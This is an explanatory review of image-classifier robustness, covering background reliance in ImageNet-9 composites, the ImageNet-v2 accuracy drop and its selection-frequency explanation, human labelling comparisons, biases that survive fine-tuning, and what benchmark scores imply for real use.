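Whether a classifier should rely on backgrounds depends on where it will be used, as with the cow in the Alpine meadow. Xiao and colleagues note that context may even be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted.

The Madry Lab researchers criticize models for relying on the background even when the object is clearly visible. They did not test people on the composite images, so their comparison with humans is partly a matter of judgement. An earlier experiment by Zhu and colleagues supports the comparison, since the network did better than the volunteers on backgrounds but not on objects.

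Composites are also an unusual test because the best policy in Mixed-Rand is to ignore the background completely, and nothing in a training set of ordinary photographs indicates this. A cow pasted onto a beach lacks the consistent light, shadows and scale of a real photograph. The same-class control accounts for flaws common to all pasted images, but it can't rule out that some objects and backgrounds clash visually for reasons unrelated to their meaning.

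The BG-gap also does not predict a model's error rate in use. That would require knowing how often misleading backgrounds occur in practice, which nobody has measured for most applications.

### Has the gap shrunk?

The closest comparison with 2020 is in *LeVLJEPA* (2026), for which Kuhn, Serra and colleagues trained three image encoders (networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers) on about 92 million captioned images. One used CLIP's training objective, one used that of SigLIP, a related model, and one used the team's own. The team then trained a simple classifier on each encoder's output for the original ImageNet-9 images.

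The BG-gaps are 12.1 points for CLIP's objective, 11.1 for SigLIP's and 11.3 for the new one. These are below the 14.3 points of the ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L, and well below the 20.2 of the one trained on the smaller set, but learning from captions has not eliminated the reliance on backgrounds. The encoders are fairly small, so the result may not hold for the largest models. The results also show why the control matters. Kuhn and colleagues describe their encoder as the least sensitive to backgrounds because its accuracy fell the least between original images and Mixed-Rand, but SigLIP's objective has a slightly smaller BG-gap.

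Among ordinary ImageNet classifiers, the improvement since AlexNet is larger, though uneven. Piekarek and Szyc (2025), in *ImageNet-BG*, pasted ImageNet objects onto new scenes and plain backgrounds. On the new scenes, AlexNet lost 25.4 points of accuracy, ResNet-152 lost 14.2, and ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network, lost 9.5. ViT-L, a large vision transformer that processes an image as a grid of patches, lost 18.0 despite being a newer design than ResNet-152, so newer designs are not always more robust. The study has no same-class control, and poor cutouts inflate the losses. On the classes whose cutouts annotators rated best, ConvNeXt-L lost only 4.9 points and ViT-L 12.3.

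The same dataset offers some evidence on whether models use the uniform to recognise a pickelhaube. Average accuracy on this class fell from 84.6% to 7.2% when the helmet was placed in new scenes. It was almost as low on plain backgrounds, at 8.2%, so the new scenery can't be the main cause. Accuracy more likely fell because the cutouts leave out the soldier, which would mean that models rely on the wearer to recognise the helmet. But annotators rated these cutouts "questionable", and damage to the helmet could also have lowered accuracy.

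Bersch and colleagues asked whether a less related background does more harm. They measured relatedness using the list of weights $u_i$ that a classifier's last layer holds for each class $i$. The distance between two classes is

$$D_{ij}=1-\frac{u_i\cdot u_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_j\|},$$

which is small when the classifier looks for similar features in both. The team rescaled and averaged these distances over ten classifiers, then tested 35 models, including CLIP, on about 954,000 composites. Every model did worse as the distance grew between the pasted object and the background's original object. The loss from the nearest classes to the farthest was 9 to 19 points, with an average of 14.5. Adjusting for the object's size and position, and for how hard each cutout and background was in general, reduced the average to 9.9.

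Accuracy fell with the distance between background and object only on average. For 76 of the 260 backgrounds in the test, it rose with distance, more often in human-related settings than in nature scenes. Background and object do seem to compete, but the pattern also depends on how distance is defined. The decline was steady when the team measured distance by a classifier's standards, but when they used WordNet's hierarchy, accuracy first fell and then rose again.

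A fall in accuracy on new backgrounds may also have other causes. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) used an image-editing model to put objects from 33 ImageNet classes into 20 settings each. A standard CLIP model lost 23.8 points of accuracy on average. The team located the image regions that most influenced each wrong answer and attributed only 15.6% of the errors to the background. Confusions between similar classes, such as a chimpanzee and a siamang, were much more common. The background's share roughly doubled when the object was smaller, which makes sense because the image then contains less information about the object.

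The 15.6% could be an underestimate, because the ape's face may still be the most influential region when the background decides between two similar apes. Even so, the figure is a reason not to attribute every loss of accuracy to the background. Agarwal and colleagues make the same criticism of CounterAnimals, a benchmark of real photographs that compares animals in common and uncommon surroundings. CLIP made more mistakes on its hard images than on its easy ones, but the share of mistakes due to the background was about the same (7.3% and 6.2%). Across 18 CLIP-type models, larger ones were generally more accurate on the new backgrounds, but the background's share of their errors was often no lower.

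Language models that accept images can have a similar weakness. *ORIC* (2025) reports a pilot test with 50 yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present in a real photograph. GPT-5 and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B answered 98% to 100% correctly when the right answer fitted the scene. The researchers then kept the photographs but asked about objects for which the scene suggested the wrong answer, such as a sheep in a rural picture that contains only a cow. Both models scored about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Using real photographs avoids the problems of pasting, but the two sets of questions differ in more than how well the object fits the scene. A cow looks similar to a sheep, so some of the second set would be harder against any background.

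## Accuracy on new test sets and new tasks

A classifier can also lose accuracy on ordinary, unedited photographs. For ImageNet-v2, Recht and colleagues took new images from Flickr, a photo-sharing site that ImageNet's builders had also used. They used only pictures uploaded around the same time as ImageNet's and gave crowd workers nearly the same instructions. Every model they tested did worse on the new images, by about 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet's fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

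### Why the drop was a puzzle

Recht and colleagues divide the drop into three parts. Write $L_S$ for a model's error rate on the old test set $S$, and $L_D$ for its error rate over all the images that the old procedure could have produced. With $S'$ and $D'$ for the new versions,

$$L_{S'}-L_S=(L_D-L_S)+(L_{D'}-L_D)+(L_{S'}-L_{D'}).$$

The first part is large if developers have tuned their models to the old test images. The second is large if the two procedures produce different kinds of images. The third is random variation in sampling, which accounts for at most about one percentage point.

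Recent models led older ones by slightly more on ImageNet-v2 than on ImageNet. Accuracy on ImageNet-v2 was about 1.11 times accuracy on ImageNet, minus 20.2 points, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Tuning to the original test set should have made the lead shrink on the new images, because the developers of recent models had the most earlier results to build on and their scores should have been the most inflated. Tuning could still have raised every model's score by the same amount, but Recht and colleagues thought it more likely that the new images were a little harder.

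They also showed how much the choice of images affects accuracy. They built two more test sets from the same pool of candidates and checked all three sets by hand for wrong labels. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on ImageNet when they took the ten images per class with the highest selection frequency (the share of annotators who say the image contains the class), and 3.2 points lower when they took images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7. It was 11.8 points lower on ImageNet-v2, whose images had an average selection frequency of 0.73. ImageNet's own images averaged 0.71 in the same measurements, so by this standard ImageNet-v2 should have been slightly easier.

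### Lucky readings

Engstrom and colleagues found a likely reason in how Recht and colleagues had matched the two sets. For each class, Recht's team sorted ImageNet images into bins by selection frequency, then drew new images in the same proportions. If 40% of ImageNet's goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures came from that bin. Most candidate images had votes from only about ten annotators, so their measured selection frequencies were noisy.

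The noise is as likely to raise a reading as to lower it, but the candidate pool was unfiltered and full of poor pictures, while ImageNet had already been filtered once. A candidate with a reading of 0.7 is therefore quite likely to be a worse picture whose reading is too high, while an ImageNet picture with the same reading is more likely to be a better one whose reading is too low.

Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins. Pile A contains coins rigged to land heads, and pile B contains fair coins. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the coins from pile B that landed heads every time, about one in 1,024. Their recorded flips are identical to those of the rigged coins. Only new flips can reveal the difference, which is why the averages of 0.73 and 0.71 had not revealed a problem.

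A simplified model shows the size of the effect. It assumes that the true selection frequencies in the pool follow a Beta$(\alpha,\beta)$ distribution, a standard distribution on the range from 0 to 1, while ImageNet's follow Beta$(\alpha+1,\beta)$, which gives more weight to higher values. Each image gets $n$ votes, and the builders are more likely to accept a candidate whose number of yes votes is more typical of ImageNet than of the pool. The chance of accepting an image with $k$ yes votes is then proportional to $k+\alpha$.

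An image with true selection frequency $s$ gets $ns$ yes votes on average, so its chance of acceptance is proportional to $ns+\alpha$. With perfect measurement the chance would be proportional to $s$ alone. The extra $\alpha$ lets in pictures that hardly anyone would select, and the new test set becomes a mixture:

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,\text{Beta}(\alpha+1,\beta)+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta).$$

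With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten votes per image, the intended distribution has a weight of 10/14, or 71%, and the unfiltered pool has the other 29%. The average selection frequency is only slightly lower than intended, at 0.57 instead of 0.60, but an image that only 10% of people would select gets in about twice as often as it should. With 40 votes per image, the intended distribution would have a weight of 91%, but no finite number of votes removes the bias entirely.

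### Measuring the images again

To check this, Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes from 40 annotators per image. They mixed images from both test sets in the same grids so that annotators could not tell which set an image came from. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-v2, whereas ImageNet-v2 had previously appeared to be two points higher.

Both averages were well above those of Recht and colleagues, probably because the new study screened its workers and put more good pictures in each grid. These changes should have affected both sets about equally, but the team also looked for the bias in the original votes, which the new set-up could not have affected. When they repeated the matching with five votes per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12% to 14%. When they matched images using only some of the votes, the chosen images averaged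 0.71 on those votes and 0.69 on the votes kept aside.

The third check is the most convincing. Before matching, the team used separate votes to remove poor candidates from the pool. If matching worked properly, the starting pool would make no difference. The resulting test set had almost the same measured selection frequency as one drawn from the full pool, but models scored about three points higher on it.

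### How much of the gap is left

The next step was to estimate how models would score on ImageNet-v2 if its true selection frequencies matched ImageNet's. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the model is right about image $x$ and 0 otherwise, and let $p_1(s)$ be the distribution of true selection frequencies in ImageNet. The adjusted accuracy is

$$\int \mathbb{E}_{v2}[f(x)\mid s(x)=s]\;p_1(s)\,ds.$$

Nobody can observe $s(x)$ directly, so Engstrom and colleagues estimated this quantity in three ways.

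| Method | Average gap left (points) | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 ± 1.0 | The original matching worked |
| Simple reweighting | 5.7 | 40 votes give the true selection frequency |
| Jackknife | 4.6 | The remaining bias is roughly proportional to $1/n$ |
| Parametric model | 3.6 ± 1.5 | Chosen families of curves fit the true frequencies and their relation to accuracy |

Simple reweighting leaves a smaller version of the original bias because 40 votes are still noisy. The jackknife estimates this remaining bias by leaving out one annotator at a time. If the bias is $c/n$, going from $n$ votes to $n-1$ changes the result by $c/(n(n-1))$, and multiplying that change by $n-1$ gives the bias. In the data, the bias grew slightly faster than $1/n$, so the jackknife probably corrects too little.

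The parametric model represents the true frequencies as a mixture of three beta distributions and accuracy as a smooth curve, both fitted to the noisy votes. The result depends on these modeling choices, although it changed little when the team varied the number of free parameters.

The model also treats annotators as interchangeable, although some tick more boxes than others regardless of the picture. Engstrom and colleagues expect that accounting for these differences would explain more of the gap. They also point out that ImageNet's pictures have passed two rounds of voting, years apart and perhaps by different standards, while the new pictures have passed only one.

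Reweighting could also err in the other direction, because it attributes to selection frequency the effects of anything correlated with it, such as small or oddly posed objects. Selection frequency is an imperfect measure of how difficult an image is for a model. Annotators may all agree that a cluttered image contains the labelled object while the model predicts another object in it. Tsipras and colleagues found that classes with higher selection frequencies generally had higher ResNet-50 accuracy, but with exceptions.

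The correction also weakens one of the original arguments against tuning. After the parametric adjustment, each extra point on ImageNet comes with 1.01 ± 0.09 points on ImageNet-v2, so the newer models' apparent extra gain may not be real. There is still no sign of diminishing returns, but the remaining 3.6-point gap could reflect some tuning as well as real differences between the images.

### People do not show the same drop

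If the new images are harder, people should also do worse on them. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested this with five of its authors, who first trained for the task. Each labelled a shuffled mix of 1,000 images from ImageNet and 1,000 from ImageNet-v2, choosing from all 1,000 classes. They could consult a labelling guide and 100 training images per class. An answer counted as correct if it matched any valid label.

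| Participant | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-v2 (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 5.9 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 0.8 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 0.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | −0.5 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 0.9 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.7 |

FixRes's accuracy dropped even though it had been trained on a billion Instagram images. Participants A, B and C had helped label the test images and then avoided them for six months. D and E had never seen the images, and their results were similar. With 1,000 images per set, the margin of error on one person's drop is roughly two percentage points either way, so human accuracy could have dropped slightly, but not by as much as the models' did.

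These results are hard to square with a single scale of difficulty. Recht and colleagues had used such a scale to illustrate why models keep their order from one test set to the next. Each image has a difficulty $\tau$, each model has a skill $s_j$, and the model is right with probability $\Phi(s_j-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. If the difficulties are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the model's accuracy is

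$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

A harder test set has a higher $\mu$, which lowers every score without changing the order. Two participants with equal scores on one set should therefore have equal scores on the other. FixRes and Person D scored almost the same on ImageNet, but Person D scored five points higher on ImageNet-v2. Something makes the new images harder for models without making them much harder for trained people.

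This is compatible with Engstrom and colleagues' account. Their annotators were untrained crowd workers viewing grids of 48 pictures, who might skip an awkward view of a boat. The trained labellers took a median of 26 seconds per image and could look at examples, so they can recognise a picture that lost votes among the crowd workers. The sampling flaw would then explain why ImageNet-v2 contains more such pictures, while the human scores show that a good classifier need not fail on them.

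The human results show that the drop is not entirely a statistical artifact, but not how large the models' weakness is after both kinds of correction. Engstrom and colleagues reported 3.6 points after adjusting for selection frequency but keeping the single labels. Shankar and colleagues reported 5 to 8 points after correcting the labels but without adjusting for selection frequency, so the two figures measure different things.

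ImageNet-v2 is now less useful for testing the strongest models, partly because it repeated ImageNet's collection process and, as Volkov and colleagues point out, reproduced its labelling problems at a similar rate. Guo found that 67% of the ImageNet-v2 images misclassified by all 66 classifiers in a set were mislabelled, according to an independent human relabelling. *LAION-C* (2025) describes older tests on unfamiliar images as less challenging for models trained on web-scale data. That may be because the models have become more robust, or because fewer kinds of image are unfamiliar to them.

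### Biases that survive fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune an ImageNet classifier, which means they continue training it on a smaller dataset for their own task. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022), a later study from Madry's group, tested whether choosing the new data carefully removes biases learned from the old data.

The paper begins with a linear classifier that has a weight vector $w$. For a training image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the gradient of the loss is

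$$(\sigma(w^\top x_i)-y_i)\,x_i,$$

where $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. Every update is a multiple of some training image. If a feature points in a direction $v$ that is perpendicular to all the new images, $w^\top v$ never changes, and the classifier stays exactly as sensitive to that feature as before. Clean data without the feature can't correct a bias towards it. Deep networks are more complicated, so the team turned to experiments.

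The lab added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures, trained a ResNet-18 on the modified dataset, and fine-tuned it on several other datasets that had no yellow squares. Adding the square to correctly classified test images caused errors more often in the resulting models than in models first trained on clean data. The effect appeared when the lab retrained only the last layer and, to a lesser degree, when it retrained the whole network. Other architectures were more resistant than ResNet-18 when the whole network was retrained.

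Bias carried over even when only a small share of the dog pictures had the square, and the amount did not clearly depend on that share. The team also added squares evenly across all classes in the new data, so that the square no longer predicted the class. This removed the bias when they retrained the whole network, but did not fully remove it when they retrained only the last layer.

More natural biases were harder to remove. In one experiment, the team trained models to tell old faces from young ones on data with four times as many old men as young men and four times as many young women as old women. They then fine-tuned the models on equal numbers of young and old men and women. The models still relied on gender more than models first trained on balanced data did, even after the team retrained the whole network. In another experiment, models first trained on pictures of dogs with people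 remained sensitive to people after fine-tuning on pictures of dogs and cats without people. This resembles the background effects in ImageNet-9, since the person is part of the dog's surroundings.

The team had deliberately strengthened the biases in those experiments. Their last experiment instead used ordinary ImageNet models, which tend to predict "chainlink fence" when an image contains a chain-like pattern. They fine-tuned such models on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, none of which is a fence. When they overlaid a chain pattern on the test images, the models' predictions shifted heavily towards particular classes, while the predictions of models trained only on CIFAR-10 stayed almost evenly spread. Yellow circles, which ImageNet models associate with tennis balls, had a similar effect.

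So a bias can survive fine-tuning on clean data, whether it was planted or learned from unaltered ImageNet data. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Few real photographs have a chain pattern across the whole frame, and a skewed distribution of predictions doesn't measure how many more mistakes the model makes than one trained from scratch. Pre-training usually raises accuracy, especially when the new dataset is small, so a developer might reasonably accept some inherited bias.

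### From a test score to a claim about use

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) sets out what else must be true before a test score supports a broader claim. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who are philosophers of science, adapt ideas from psychological testing, where intelligence test scores raise similar problems. They break the reasoning into steps, each with its own conditions. Four of them matter for using a classifier outside its test set.

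| Step | Claim | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The score holds for new images from the same source | The test images are independent of the model, randomly sampled and numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It holds on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is stable across related tasks and image sources, and the score is informative about other measures |
| Conceptualization | It holds for the task in general | The benchmark captures the task, the images represent the classes, and the measure reflects success |
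| Decision | Someone should act on the score for a given purpose | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair across groups and has no harmful wider effects |

Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that model rankings on ImageNet carry over to other datasets much better than scores do. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* makes the same point with ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on ImageNot from scratch, they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Rankings can still change when models have learned from different data. For example, EVA-02 and SigLIP2-g swapped places when Volkov and colleagues tested them on cropped images.

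Suppose a wildlife park wants to count animals with camera traps and is considering a model that scores 85% on ImageNet. The score is a fair reason to shortlist the model but a poor basis for predicting that 15% of the counts will be wrong. Even the classifiers that Beery and colleagues trained on camera-trap images did much worse at new locations. Engstrom and colleagues explained most of the drop on ImageNet-v2, but that doesn't help the park, because it cannot reweight its pictures to make them as recognisable as ImageNet's, and many will show only part of an animal at night.

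The park would need to label a sample of its own pictures, from cameras that weren't in the model's training data, and measure the errors there. It would also have to decide which errors matter, since missing a rare species may be worse than miscounting deer, and the average score on either dataset doesn't account for that.

The Madry group's studies covered here all used research datasets and did not observe deployed systems, so they identify ways a classifier could fail in use but do not measure how often such failures occur.
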